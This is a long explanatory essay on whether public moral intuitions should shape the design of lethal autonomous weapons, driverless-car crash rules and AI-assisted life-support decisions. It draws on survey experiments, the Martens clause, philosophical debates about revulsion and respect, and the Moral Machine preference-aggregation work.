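# Should public moral intuitions about machine killing constrain the design of AI systems?

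## The question and the ideas it rests on

Many people think that a machine should not decide who dies. Psychologists find this reaction when they ask people about weapons, cars and hospitals, and campaigners against autonomous weapons appeal to it when they call for a ban. The people who design, sell and regulate such machines have to decide how much weight to give it. Some treat it as a limit on what anyone may build, some as a mistake that better information would correct, and others take positions in between. Most of the debate concerns three cases.

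In the weapon case, a machine picks its own human target and fires. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. A sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area fits the definition. So do the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, though most people find these less troubling because they shoot at incoming missiles and rockets. Military AI in general is already in use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites autonomous drones in Ukraine's defence against Russia and reports that AI helped select targets for the US air strikes on Iran in 2026.

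In the car case, a driverless car cannot avoid a crash and must save either its passenger or a pedestrian. Such crashes are rare, but they are an extreme case of something the car does on every trip. It shifts risk between people, as Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) note in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. If it keeps a little further from the truck on its right, its passengers are safer and the cyclist on its left is less safe.

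In the life-support case, a medical AI decides to let a patient die. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues set their version in 2051, in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*. A man named Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. An advanced AI reviews his data and concludes that he will probably never regain consciousness, and a machine turns off his ventilator. Real systems do much less. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) built a tool from the choices that 36 Amsterdam intensive-care doctors made about 25 invented patients. A doctor enters a patient's details, sees what share of colleagues would continue treatment (9% in one example), and then decides. Other researchers want AI "surrogates" that would use health records and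 recorded conversations to help work out what a patient would have chosen. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) examines this proposal.

The weapon is designed to kill, while the car's makers want no one to die. Doctors already withdraw life support, and most people accept it. Someone who objects to a machine's role in all three cases is therefore probably objecting to the machine itself, but someone who objects only to the weapon may just be against killing.

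### Intuitions, attitudes, preferences and considered judgements

People use "what the public thinks" for at least four different things.

A moral intuition is a judgement that something is right or wrong, made without conscious reasoning. The best-known account of how these intuitions work is by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) describes how people respond to a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception and coming to no harm. Most people immediately say it was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, remember the contraception, try another reason, and many end by saying they just know it's wrong. Someone who condemns an autonomous weapon, and still condemns it just as strongly after learning that it would hit fewer civilians than a soldier would, may be doing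 the same thing. Haidt offered his account as a plausible description of how people judge, and said explicitly that it didn't describe how they should. He also cited evidence that following moral intuitions often leads to bad results in public policy.

A survey attitude is the evaluation a person gives when a researcher asks for one. Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. A person's answer might come from an intuition, a dislike of war or a bad experience with a chatbot. The researchers argue that most people know little about military technology and rely on mental shortcuts, and their results fit that. Across six military uses of AI, the best predictor of support was whether a person thought AI was good for society. Moral opposition to lethal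 autonomy mattered mainly for the one use in which a machine kills with no human involved.

A preference ranks options without necessarily rejecting any of them. In a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises, 71% of respondents would rather their country fought with remotely operated weapons than with autonomous ones, but this doesn't mean that 71% think autonomous weapons are wrong. Preferences also depend on the position people imagine themselves in. Bonnefon and colleagues explain that researchers can get different answers about the car case when they ask people to imagine being the passenger, being another road user, or not knowing which they will be. Instead of asking, some researchers put people in a virtual car and watch what they do.

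The fourth thing, a considered judgement, differs from the others in how a person reaches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* lists the conditions proposed by the philosopher John Rawls: the person is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, has nothing to gain or lose from the answer, and is confident in the judgement. Rawls started from such judgements in reflective equilibrium, a method of justification that adjusts judgements about cases and general principles until they fit together. "No machine should decide who dies" could be one person's intuition and another's considered judgement. It could be wrong in both cases, because meeting Rawls's conditions doesn't guarantee a right answer.

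Pollsters record attitudes and stated preferences. They can only infer intuitions, for instance when people keep their verdict after running out of reasons. They mostly miss considered judgements, because an ordinary questionnaire does little to make people informed or reflective; one of the life-support experiments took participants four minutes.

### How to read a survey experiment

Much of the evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers write two or more versions of a text, give each respondent one at random, and compare the answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference in the text must be the cause.

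In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray told 242 people in the United States and Canada that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and half read that an autonomous computer program would. Everyone rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.33 for the human driver and 2.80 for the program.

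Is a gap of 1.53 points big? That depends on how much people differ from each other anyway, and Cohen's *d* takes this into account. It divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spreads of the two groups into one figure. Here it is about 0.96, so *d* is 1.6, meaning the groups' averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart.

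By the usual benchmarks, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these benchmarks are arbitrary, and that an intervention that reliably reduced suicides with a *d* of only 0.1 would matter a great deal. Benchmarks also vary by field. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 for social psychology. A *d* of 1.6 is very large by any of these standards. Lakens also describes a more intuitive measure, the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. This chance is 50% when there is no effect and about 87% when *d* is 1.6, assuming the answers follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

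Cohen's *d*, though, measures the gap between two groups, not where either group sits on the scale. The program's 2.80 is only slightly below the midpoint of 3, which looks more like doubt than revulsion. Much of the gap exists because people readily accepted the human driver. In another experiment, a decision-maker chose risky surgery for an injured child and the child died. The *d* was 0.79, and even the human doctor averaged 2.81.

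The method also requires that the versions differ only in the thing being tested, which is hard to arrange. In the surgery study, Bigman and Gray described the doctor as having a great capacity for emotional compassion and the computer as totally lacking it. Readers could have been reacting to that description as much as to a machine making the decision. To address this, Bigman and Gray ran a similar study, about a missile strike, without the line about compassion.

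Researchers can vary the circumstances as well as the decider. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports a 2015 American experiment in which 41% supported autonomous weapons described as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% supported them when they were described as protecting US soldiers and more effective. Researchers can also vary the decider and the decision together, as Laakasuo and colleagues did by having either a human or a robot doctor turn life support off or leave it on. This design can detect human-robot asymmetry, the finding that people often judge the same decision differently when a machine makes it than when a human does. A related idea, algorithm aversion, is a preference for a human decision-maker over an algorithm even when the algorithm performs as well or better.

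### Degrees of human control

"The machine decides" covers a range of arrangements, and the three cases don't offer the same ones.

| Human role | Weapon | Car | Life support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine advises, human decides | Software suggests targets for a later air strike | Car warns the driver of a pedestrian | Tool shows what other doctors would do |
| Human approves each action | Operator confirms each shot | No time in a crash | Doctor signs off before the ventilator stops |
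| Human can interrupt | Operator watches and can abort | Driver can take the wheel, if quick enough | Staff can cancel during a waiting period |
| No human involved | Sentry gun fires on its own | Car "chooses" whom to hit | System stops the ventilator on its own |

The second row is human authorisation, which means a person must approve each lethal or high-stakes action before the machine takes it. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop", and they call the third and fourth rows "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

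The boundaries are blurry. *Warfare* classes a sentry gun as out of the loop, even though a commander can switch it off, because once active it both selects and engages its targets. It adds that a human's ability to monitor and react to such systems is far below the machine's own. An off switch is of little use to someone who has half a second to press it. Similarly, an officer who approves a target every few seconds, with no means of checking any of them, is formally in the loop but contributes very little. This is why many writers ask for meaningful human control, in which a person understands the system, can intervene in time and can be held responsible for the result. Without it there may be a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and it seems no one can fairly be held responsible.

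Public reactions don't follow the rows of the table neatly. In the nine-country survey, fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, which suggests that people care most about the bottom row. But Laakasuo and colleagues found that approval for withdrawing life support was lower even when an AI only made a recommendation and a human doctor made the decision, so people seem to object even to AI advice on some decisions.

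### Four things "constrain" can mean

Suppose that the public's reaction should constrain design. Constrain what, exactly?

Public moral intuitions could constrain whether a system is built at all, as supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons want, or how much control humans keep over it. A rule that a human must approve every strike would still allow very sophisticated weapons, including ones that find and track people by themselves. These two constraints are easy to confuse because a ban on *autonomous* weapons is, in effect, a rule about control, and would still allow remotely piloted drones.

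The reaction could also settle which rule the machine follows, such as whether a car should favour its passenger or the pedestrian, or how much a patient's age should count. In the Amsterdam tool, age and the values of the patient or family were among the factors given the most weight. A researcher who asks people whom the car should hit assumes that the car will choose, so a respondent who thinks no car should ever choose cannot say so.

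Another question is who makes these choices. The weights in the Amsterdam tool came from a choice experiment with intensive-care doctors, and no patients or members of the public took part. Ethicists could make them instead, but a German national ethics committee could not agree on whether a car should put its passengers or other road users first. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, car-industry experts are more inclined than the general population to save passengers. Someone could think the public has poor intuitions about crashes and still think it has the right, through its legislature, to set the rule.

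Evidence about one kind of constraint may therefore be useless for another. One kind can also substitute for another. In *'That's just weird'*, an interview study of experts on driverless cars, one participant held that a human must approve either the rule or the action. There is no time to approve the action in a crash, so on this view a human has to exercise control earlier, by writing or approving the rule. With a weapon there is often time to approve both, and someone who would accept an approved rule in a car may well reject it in a drone.

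There are four views on how much weight the public's reaction deserves. The first is that widespread revulsion at machine killing binds designers even if the machine would perform better than a person. The second is that researchers should measure the public's preferences in detail and engineers should build the results into the machine. The third, a more demanding view close to Rawls's, is that an intuition counts only if people still hold it after learning the facts and testing it against arguments and their other principles. The fourth, which puts outcomes first, is that designers should set the intuition aside whenever following it would lead to more deaths than it prevents.

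## The view that public revulsion should bind designers

People who hold this view often put it in legal terms. In April 2018 the African Group, which represents African states at the United Nations, asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Why we need a pre-emptive ban on killer robots* (2018) quotes the group's statement that letting machines decide who lives or dies is "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience". The phrase "public conscience" comes from the Martens clause, a provision of the law of war that appeals to "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. If the African Group read the clause correctly, public revulsion may already have legal force.

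### The Martens clause

The clause began as a diplomatic compromise. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the great powers wanted a treaty on what an occupying army could do, but smaller countries thought the proposed rules protected their civilians too little. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens broke the deadlock with a paragraph for the preamble that gave people some protection even where the treaty had no rule. Versions of it have since appeared in the Geneva Conventions and most treaties that ban weapons. Under the 1977 wording, civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers are still protected by legal principles that come from custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of public conscience".

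Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens Clause adds to existing law. The philosopher Robert Sparrow describes three readings in *Ethics as a source of law* (2017), a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog. On the narrow reading, which powerful states tend to prefer, the clause only restates that customary law still applies where no treaty does. On the broad reading, which human rights organisations often prefer, public conscience is a source of law in its own right, so a weapon that offends public conscience can be illegal even if no treaty mentions it. On the moderate reading, lawyers may use public conscience to interpret existing rules but can't derive a new ban from it.

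The narrow reading takes "public conscience" to mean just custom, which makes the phrase redundant. This is a problem because lawyers normally interpret a treaty so that each of its terms has some effect. But it doesn't establish the broad reading, because the phrase also has an effect under the moderate one.

In *Heed the Call* (2018), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, argued that autonomous weapons would violate both the clause's principles of humanity and its dictates of public conscience, and that states should therefore ban them by treaty before anyone deploys them. Governments set a precedent in 1995 when they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, which critics had called "socially unacceptable" and "abhorrent to the conscience of humanity". The precedent isn't exact, because those critics objected to what the lasers do to their victims, whereas a missile does the same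 thing to a person whether a human or a computer chose the target.

Human Rights Watch accepts that polls alone aren't enough to establish what the public conscience is, because the wording of a question can influence the answers and people may answer without thinking about morality. It also cites the views of experts and governments. Thousands of AI researchers, more than 160 religious leaders and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners had spoken out against the weapons, and 26 states supported a ban.

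Some of this evidence has little to do with revulsion. The AI researchers' open letter warned mainly of an arms race, which is a worry about consequences. Nearly all the states that spoke at a meeting in April 2018 wanted to keep human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch treats this as equivalent to supporting a ban, but only 26 states had asked for one. Human Rights Watch also urged governments to speak out against the weapons, partly in order to "develop the existing public conscience". The campaigners were therefore helping to produce the evidence they cited, though this was not dishonest, since people's consciences do develop through argument.

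Sparrow is more sceptical of both polls and experts. The relevant public is the whole world, and nobody has a reliable way to poll it. Most respondents know little about the weapons, and public opinion can change fast enough to leave the law unclear. Experts on new weapons tend to come from the powerful countries that are developing them, and many are close to the military. He distinguishes "the conscience of the public", which is just the sum of people's opinions, from "the public conscience", which is what people conclude after open and inclusive debate. In a debate people have to give reasons that others could accept, which pushes them away from self-interest.

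This makes the broad reading more plausible, but it also means that a gut reaction has no legal force until it has survived debate. Sparrow says he hasn't shown that the public conscience, understood this way, rules out autonomous weapons. The clause is also part of the law of war, so it doesn't cover cars or hospitals. Anyone who thinks that revulsion itself should bind designers needs a moral argument as well.

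### How a convention can make an act disrespectful

Sparrow published such an argument in 2016 and explained it that year in *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by Ethics & International Affairs. He thinks autonomous weapons will probably be able to tell soldiers from civilians in some settings, such as submarine warfare, though critics often say they never will. The idea of computers choosing whom to kill still horrifies many people, and he wanted to know what could justify that reaction if inaccuracy didn't.

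His answer is about the relationship between the people who kill and the people they kill. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we deliberately do to another person, even in war, should express an attitude to that person and not just to the situation. One might object that an autonomous weapon leaves no relationship at all, because nobody decides that this particular person should die. That thought belongs to the dignity objection, the claim that being killed by a machine's decision wrongs the victim however accurate the machine is. But Sparrow also considers the case in which the commander who launches the weapon is the killer and the robot is only a tool. He argues that the commander then has a relationship with the victims, and that it is one of disrespect. The argument runs roughly as follows:

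1. Soldiers may kill their enemies, but they still owe them respect as human beings.
2. Shared social understandings partly determine what counts as respect. It is wrong to mutilate an enemy's corpse, for example, but societies differ about what mutilation is. Burning a body might be an insult in one society and an honour in another.
3. Someone who violates such a convention acts disrespectfully, even though the convention could have been different and may change.
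4. Widespread revulsion at "killer robots" shows that, by our present conventions, sending a robot to kill people expresses deep disrespect for their humanity.
5. Sending one is therefore wrong, however accurate it is, and countries are justified in trying to ban such weapons.

Insults are an example of how a mere convention can create a real wrong, which is the part of the third step that may look suspicious. A word is offensive only because people treat it as offensive, and in a hundred years it may be harmless, but calling someone by it today is still an insult. The philosopher Richard Dean makes a similar point in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* (2022). If a society has a convention against touching strangers with the left hand, deliberately doing so there is disrespectful, whether the convention began as hygiene, religion or superstition.

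Sparrow puts autonomous weapons in the category of *mala in se*, or "evils in themselves", along with poison gas and rape as a weapon of war. Dean quotes him as saying that the strength and popularity of the intuition is "sufficient justification to try to establish such a prohibition".

The fourth step is the weakest, because it depends on facts about the public that nobody has established. The political scientist Charli Carpenter ran a survey to test whether revulsion was as widespread as Human Rights Watch had claimed, and found that most Americans opposed the weapons (*How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, 2016). But Dean points out that the survey didn't ask them why. Some may have doubted the technology, and others may have been pacifists. He estimates from a later survey, which did ask for reasons, that perhaps 40% of people feel unease or revulsion, and he calls even this weak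 evidence. If most people don't have this reaction, it is a poor sign of a shared convention. And people who say that machines shouldn't be allowed to kill aren't necessarily saying anything about respect for the victim.

### How this differs from trusting disgust

The argument may sound like a sophisticated way of saying that autonomous weapons are wrong because they disgust people. Critics often attribute that kind of reasoning to the bioethicist Leon Kass, who wrote about human cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) wrote that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". He argued that our horror at incest between father and daughter, even with consent, or at eating human flesh is not discredited because nobody can fully explain it. On this view, Haidt's volunteers had no reason to be embarrassed when they condemned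 a harmless case of incest and then ran out of reasons.

Kass treats widespread revulsion as *prima facie* evidence, meaning evidence that stands until someone rebuts it, and puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss it. He also writes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. He then gives ordinary arguments against cloning, for instance that it would be an unethical experiment on the resulting child. Dean thinks that people who read Kass as treating disgust as proof are probably being uncharitable.

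Kass and Sparrow differ mainly over what revulsion is evidence of. Kass sees it as a response to a wrong that would exist even if nobody felt anything. He insists that the family ties cloning would disturb are natural, not conventions that people can easily change. Sparrow sees revulsion as evidence of a convention that is part of what makes the act wrong.

This matters when someone offers a debunking argument, which tries to show that an intuition is no evidence because its cause has nothing to do with moral truth. If people dislike killer robots only because they have seen too many films about them, that is a serious problem for anyone who reasons about robots as Kass reasons about cloning, because films are not a reliable guide to right and wrong. It matters much less to Sparrow, because a convention that came from films is still a convention, just as a word can be an insult wherever it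 came from.

### Does a convention need good reasons behind it?

The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied to Sparrow in *Robots and Respect* (2016). Their main objection is that autonomous weapons don't differ morally from weapons that armies already use, such as artillery. In a passage Dean quotes, they accept that "public aversion to a technology counts against its adoption", but they note that many things influence public opinion and only some of them have anything to do with moral truth. They argue that ethicists shouldn't let public aversion decide the matter, especially when they can find no solid moral distinction behind it.

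This is a good reply to someone who treats revulsion as a way of detecting moral truth. It is less effective against Sparrow, who thinks a convention can matter without being a sign of anything deeper. To answer him, Jenkins and Purves also need to claim that conventions of respect count only when good reasons support them.

Dean tests that claim with two imaginary requests. In one, a country at war asks its enemy to send only soldiers of northern European descent against it, because its traditions hold that only people of its own race are worthy opponents. Dean thinks this request deserves no weight, which seems to support Jenkins and Purves. In the other, a country asks its enemy not to use ammunition containing copper, because its religion teaches that copper contaminates the soul. The enemy may regard this as superstition, but Dean thinks it has at least some moral reason to comply if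 copper-free ammunition works just as well. So a convention can deserve respect even if there are no good reasons behind it.

Dean attributes the different verdict in the first case to the racist ideals behind the request. Another relevant difference is that an army that granted the racist request would demean its own soldiers, while using different ammunition demeans nobody. Revulsion at killer robots looks more like the copper case, since a robot has no feelings to hurt and keeping it out of battle insults no one. But the cases differ if the robot would have killed fewer civilians. Jenkins and Purves suggest that an ordinary understanding of respect then allows an army to use the autonomous weapon, and the civilians who would otherwise die could certainly complain if it didn't.

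In both of Dean's cases, the people making the request are the ones who may be shot, whereas most people who answer polls about autonomous weapons are not at that risk. Burning an enemy's body could be respectful under the conventions of the army that does it but an outrage under those of the dead soldier's family. If the two sides in a war disagree about robots in the same way, someone has to decide whose convention counts. Step 4 of the argument refers to "our" conventions and leaves this question open.

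### How strong is the reason?

Dean concludes that widespread revulsion gives designers and governments a real but weak reason not to build autonomous weapons. He distinguishes basic respect for persons, which many Kantian philosophers treat as the foundation of most or all moral duties, from symbolic respect, which people show by following conventions. Symbolic respect matters because it is one way of respecting persons, but saving lives is usually a more important way. A rule about the left hand should not make anyone hesitate to use both hands to pull a stranger from a burning car. Likewise, the army should use copper ammunition if it would end the war sooner and with much less suffering.

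These examples make the reason look weaker than it may be. The rules about copper and the left hand are minor, at least to outsiders. Dean mentions the treatment of corpses as a more profound convention but doesn't test his conclusion on it. Suppose soldiers could stop an attack on a village only by cutting off a dead enemy's finger to unlock his phone. Most people would probably accept this, but they probably wouldn't if it only saved the soldiers an hour's work. A convention about respect can therefore give way to saving lives and still outweigh a good deal of convenience.

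The strength of the reason also depends on whom the disrespect wrongs. Dean often describes it as disrespect towards the people who hold the convention, because ignoring their feelings implies that the feelings don't matter. Disrespect of that kind does sound minor. But Sparrow is mainly concerned with the person the robot kills. On his account, the convention determines which acts disrespect that person, and the duty not to disrespect people may be very strong even if its details are conventional. Similarly, societies disagree about what counts as mutilating a corpse, but that doesn't show that the duty not to mutilate the dead is weak.

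Even so, Sparrow doesn't think the duty always takes priority. In a note to his rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), he grants that only the most hardline philosophers think some acts are forbidden no matter how many lives are at stake. He suggests instead that the use of such a weapon "will be a moral tragedy even if it saves lives". But he adds that anyone who would use any weapon as soon as it did some good doesn't really believe that some weapons are evil in themselves. He and Dean thus agree that saving enough lives could justify using an autonomous weapon, but they disagree about how many is enough, and neither gives a figure.

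A reason of this kind matters most to designers when they can follow it without losing much. If a human operator can approve each shot without making the weapon less accurate, even a weak reason is enough to require it. The same would apply to life support if medicine has a similar convention, because a doctor usually has time to sign off before a machine turns off a ventilator. In a car crash, nobody has time to approve anything, so following the revulsion could mean giving up the system and any lives it would save.

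### What if the revulsion fades?

Sparrow admits, as Dean notes, that the public's revulsion may fade as autonomous weapons become a familiar part of war. In the interview he agrees that many people once thought submarine warfare deeply unethical, and submarines are now ordinary weapons. But seeing a weapon in use can also strengthen revulsion. Outrage at what poison gas had done to soldiers in the First World War helped to get it banned. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons resemble submarines in an important way, because both are very useful to militaries.

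Fading revulsion would cause different problems for the two kinds of argument. On a view like Kass's, the wrong would remain and people would stop noticing it. He complains that films, jokes and new fertility treatments had already made people more receptive to the idea of cloning, and he quotes Dostoevsky's line that "man gets used to everything". This reasoning protects his position from changes in opinion but also makes it hard to test, because continued horror counts as evidence of a wrong, while the loss of horror may count only as evidence of moral decline.

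On Sparrow's view, the wrong would disappear along with the convention. The first people killed by autonomous weapons would still have suffered disrespect, because the convention existed when they died. But a government could make the practice acceptable by continuing it for long enough. Sparrow himself raised a similar problem about polls, that a standard tied to current opinion can change when opinion does.

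He answers that people should act while they still have the intuition. In the interview he says societies are now at a decision point and could make refusing to send robots to kill part of what it means to be an ethical soldier, as they did with refusing to rape prisoners. A treaty could help preserve that convention, and the ban on blinding lasers shows that governments can sometimes agree on a treaty early.

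The existence of a convention is a reason to follow it, but not a reason to stop it from changing. If soldiers and civilians on all sides came to see a robot's shot as no more insulting than a torpedo, then on Sparrow's account it would no longer be disrespectful, and it is hard to say what anyone would have lost. A supporter of the ban therefore needs some other reason to keep the convention alive. Sparrow has argued separately that autonomous weapons would increase the risk of accidental war, which is one such reason. But anyone who relies on it is defending the revulsion because it is useful, and would have to stop defending it if the weapons turned out to make war less likely.

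## The view that public preferences should be measured and built in

Sparrow treats public opinion as a reason not to build a machine, but other researchers, mostly psychologists and computer scientists, use it as guidance on how to program one. They assume that driverless cars are coming and that in some crashes the software will have to determine who is hit, so they ask people who it should be.

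Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, argue that society should agree on the rules before it lets machines decide who lives and who dies, and not leave them to engineers or ethicists. People have never before let a machine make that decision in a fraction of a second. The researchers also argue that driverless cars could prevent many deaths, but only if people buy them and tolerate them on the road. They conclude that even a rule every ethicist endorsed would be "useless" if it made citizens reject the cars.

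Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that ethicists still haven't agreed on principles to program after centuries of debate, and they propose combining many people's opinions instead. They quote a suggestion that this could also cancel out individual moral mistakes. That would work for mistakes that differ from person to person, but not for a prejudice that most people share.

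### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a game-like website about a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors see pictures of both outcomes and click on the one they think the car should choose. Each round has 13 of these crashes. Visitors can't tell the car to toss a coin, and they can avoid answering only by skipping the game. The site opened in June 2016 and gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

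Each group has between one and five characters, drawn from 20 types that include a baby, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. The software varies nine attributes of the crash, which makes about 26 million possible crashes, so the researchers look at what each attribute does on average. Their measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age it is:

AMCE(age) = average over all the other attributes of [P(spare the group if young) − P(spare the group if elderly)]

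Here P is the probability that respondents spare the group. The software sets the other attributes at random, so if people spare the young more often, age must be the reason. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list all nine results:

| Respondents tended to spare | Rather than | AMCE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 |
| More lives | Fewer lives | 0.51 |
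| The young | The elderly | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally | Jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| People of higher social status | People of lower status | 0.35 |
| Fit people | Unfit people | 0.16 |
| Women | Men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 |
| Those in the way if the car swerves | Those in the way if it stays on course | 0.06 |

When a crash must kill either young people or elderly people, a gap of 0.49 means that people spared the young about 75% of the time. The average would be the same whether three quarters of people always spare the young or everybody does so in three crashes out of four.

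Awad and colleagues suggest that the three strongest preferences could be building blocks for a discussion of machine ethics, though the strength of these preferences varied between broad groups of countries. They compare the preferences with rules a German ethics commission proposed in 2017. The commission agreed that humans come before animals, left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and prohibited any distinction by age. The researchers don't say Germany must change the rule on age, but they warn of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. They also accept that visitors to a website about driverless cars are not a representative sample of any country.

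### Turning answers into decisions

Noothigattu and colleagues used 18.25 million of the answers, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that could make the choice itself. It works in four steps.

1. Each voter compares pairs of crash outcomes, about 14 pairs on average. The system describes every outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or doctors are in the group and whether they are crossing legally.
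2. For each voter, the software estimates how much weight that person gives to each of the 23 numbers.
3. The software averages these weights across all voters to get a single set.
4. In a crash, the car uses the averaged weights to score the outcomes still open to it, and picks the one with the highest score.

If *x* is the list of numbers that describes an outcome and *β* is a voter's list of weights, the voter's score for the outcome is *β·x*, which means each number times its weight, all added together. People don't always answer the same way, so the model includes some randomness. The probability that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is:

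P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(*β·x* − *β·z*)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which gives 50% when the two scores are equal and about 84% when *x* scores one point more. The third step happens in advance because a car wouldn't have time to run 1.3 million models just before a crash. The researchers intend the fourth step only for cases in which every technical way to avoid the crash has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do.

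Averaging the weights may look like a mere shortcut, but it also avoids an old problem with voting. Suppose three voters rank three crash policies:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Save the most lives | Save the youngest | Stay in lane |
| Ben | Save the youngest | Stay in lane | Save the most lives |
| Chloe | Stay in lane | Save the most lives | Save the youngest |

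Ana and Chloe prefer saving the most lives to saving the youngest. Ana and Ben prefer saving the youngest to staying in lane. Ben and Chloe prefer staying in lane to saving the most lives. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever policy the car follows, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative.

Scores can't run in a circle. Suppose the voters score the policies out of 10 as follows:

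| Voter | Save the most lives | Save the youngest | Stay in lane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Chloe | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.3 |

Saving the most lives wins, even though two of the three voters would rather the car stayed in its lane. If Chloe had given saving the most lives 5 instead of 8, her ranking would be the same but saving the youngest would win. The result therefore depends on how strongly people feel. A vote doesn't record this, so the system has to infer it from how consistently each person chooses. Someone who nearly always spares the young gets a larger weight for age than someone who wavers, and so has more influence on the average.

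Noothigattu and colleagues prove that most familiar voting rules would choose the outcome with the highest score, so nobody needs to argue about which rule is best. But the proof applies to the averaged model, in which any circular majority preferences have already disappeared. Their test on the real data is more reassuring, because with two possible outcomes, the averaged model chose the same one as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. A circle among three outcomes would make the averaged model contradict the majority on at least one pair, so circles must be rare among these modelled voters.

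It is less certain that the modelled voters resemble the real ones. In simulations that described each outcome with only ten numbers, 30 comparisons per voter identified the right winner 84.3% of the time. Each real voter made about 14 comparisons between outcomes described with 23 numbers. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which extends the method, warns that such a system should not reward people for lying about their preferences or voting several times, but visitors to the Moral Machine could play as many rounds as they liked.

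### Approving of a car and buying it

People want conflicting things from self-driving cars, though the arguments from consent and adoption assume that they want one thing. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who also worked on the Moral Machine, report that people tended to agree that everyone would be better off if cars minimised casualties, even by sacrificing their own passengers. They wanted other people to ride in such cars, but few would want to ride in one themselves if they could have a car that protected them at all costs (quoted in Furey and Hill, *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, 2020).

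This is a social dilemma because each buyer is safer in a self-protective car whatever other people buy, but more people die if everyone buys one. Governments often solve such problems by making everyone follow the same rule. However, most respondents disapproved of a law requiring casualty-minimising cars, and the researchers feared that such a law would delay the adoption of driverless cars. If, to use invented figures, driverless cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year and the casualty-minimising rule would prevent another 100, a one-year delay would lead to as many deaths as the rule would prevent in 100 years.

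So the program people approve of can differ from the one they would buy. They approve of a car that sacrifices its passenger, but a designer who wants people to buy the car would not build it that way. One could argue that moral approval should still decide the design, since somebody can sincerely support a tax and not pay it voluntarily. But people who support a tax usually support a law that collects it, and most of these respondents did not support a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers.

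Furey and Hill think the dilemma is an illusion, and they blame the Moral Machine for spreading it. They argue that people don't really believe a car should always minimise deaths. Suppose a car must hit one of two others, and only one of the drivers is wearing a seatbelt. To minimise deaths, it should hit the driver with the seatbelt, who is more likely to survive, but that seems wrong because it punishes people for being careful. Most people also think that parents may refuse to kill their own four children to save five strangers. According to Furey and Hill, a car that took all this into account would be both moral and easy to sell.

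Their examples show that people care about more than the number of deaths, but not that people think a car should favour its passengers. A parent may have a special duty to a child, but a company that sells cars to everyone doesn't have that duty to its customers' children. The respondents in 2016 also approved of cars that sacrifice passengers. The Moral Machine can't have influenced them, because it opened in the same month that the paper reporting their answers came out.

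### Are preferences a basis for policy?

The philosopher John Harris rejects the whole project. Paulo and colleagues quote his complaint that "neither science nor ethics is produced by casting votes". He compares the Moral Machine to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would like. In his view, public morality develops slowly through history, art and experience, whereas the website collects quick, uninformed answers from people playing a game.

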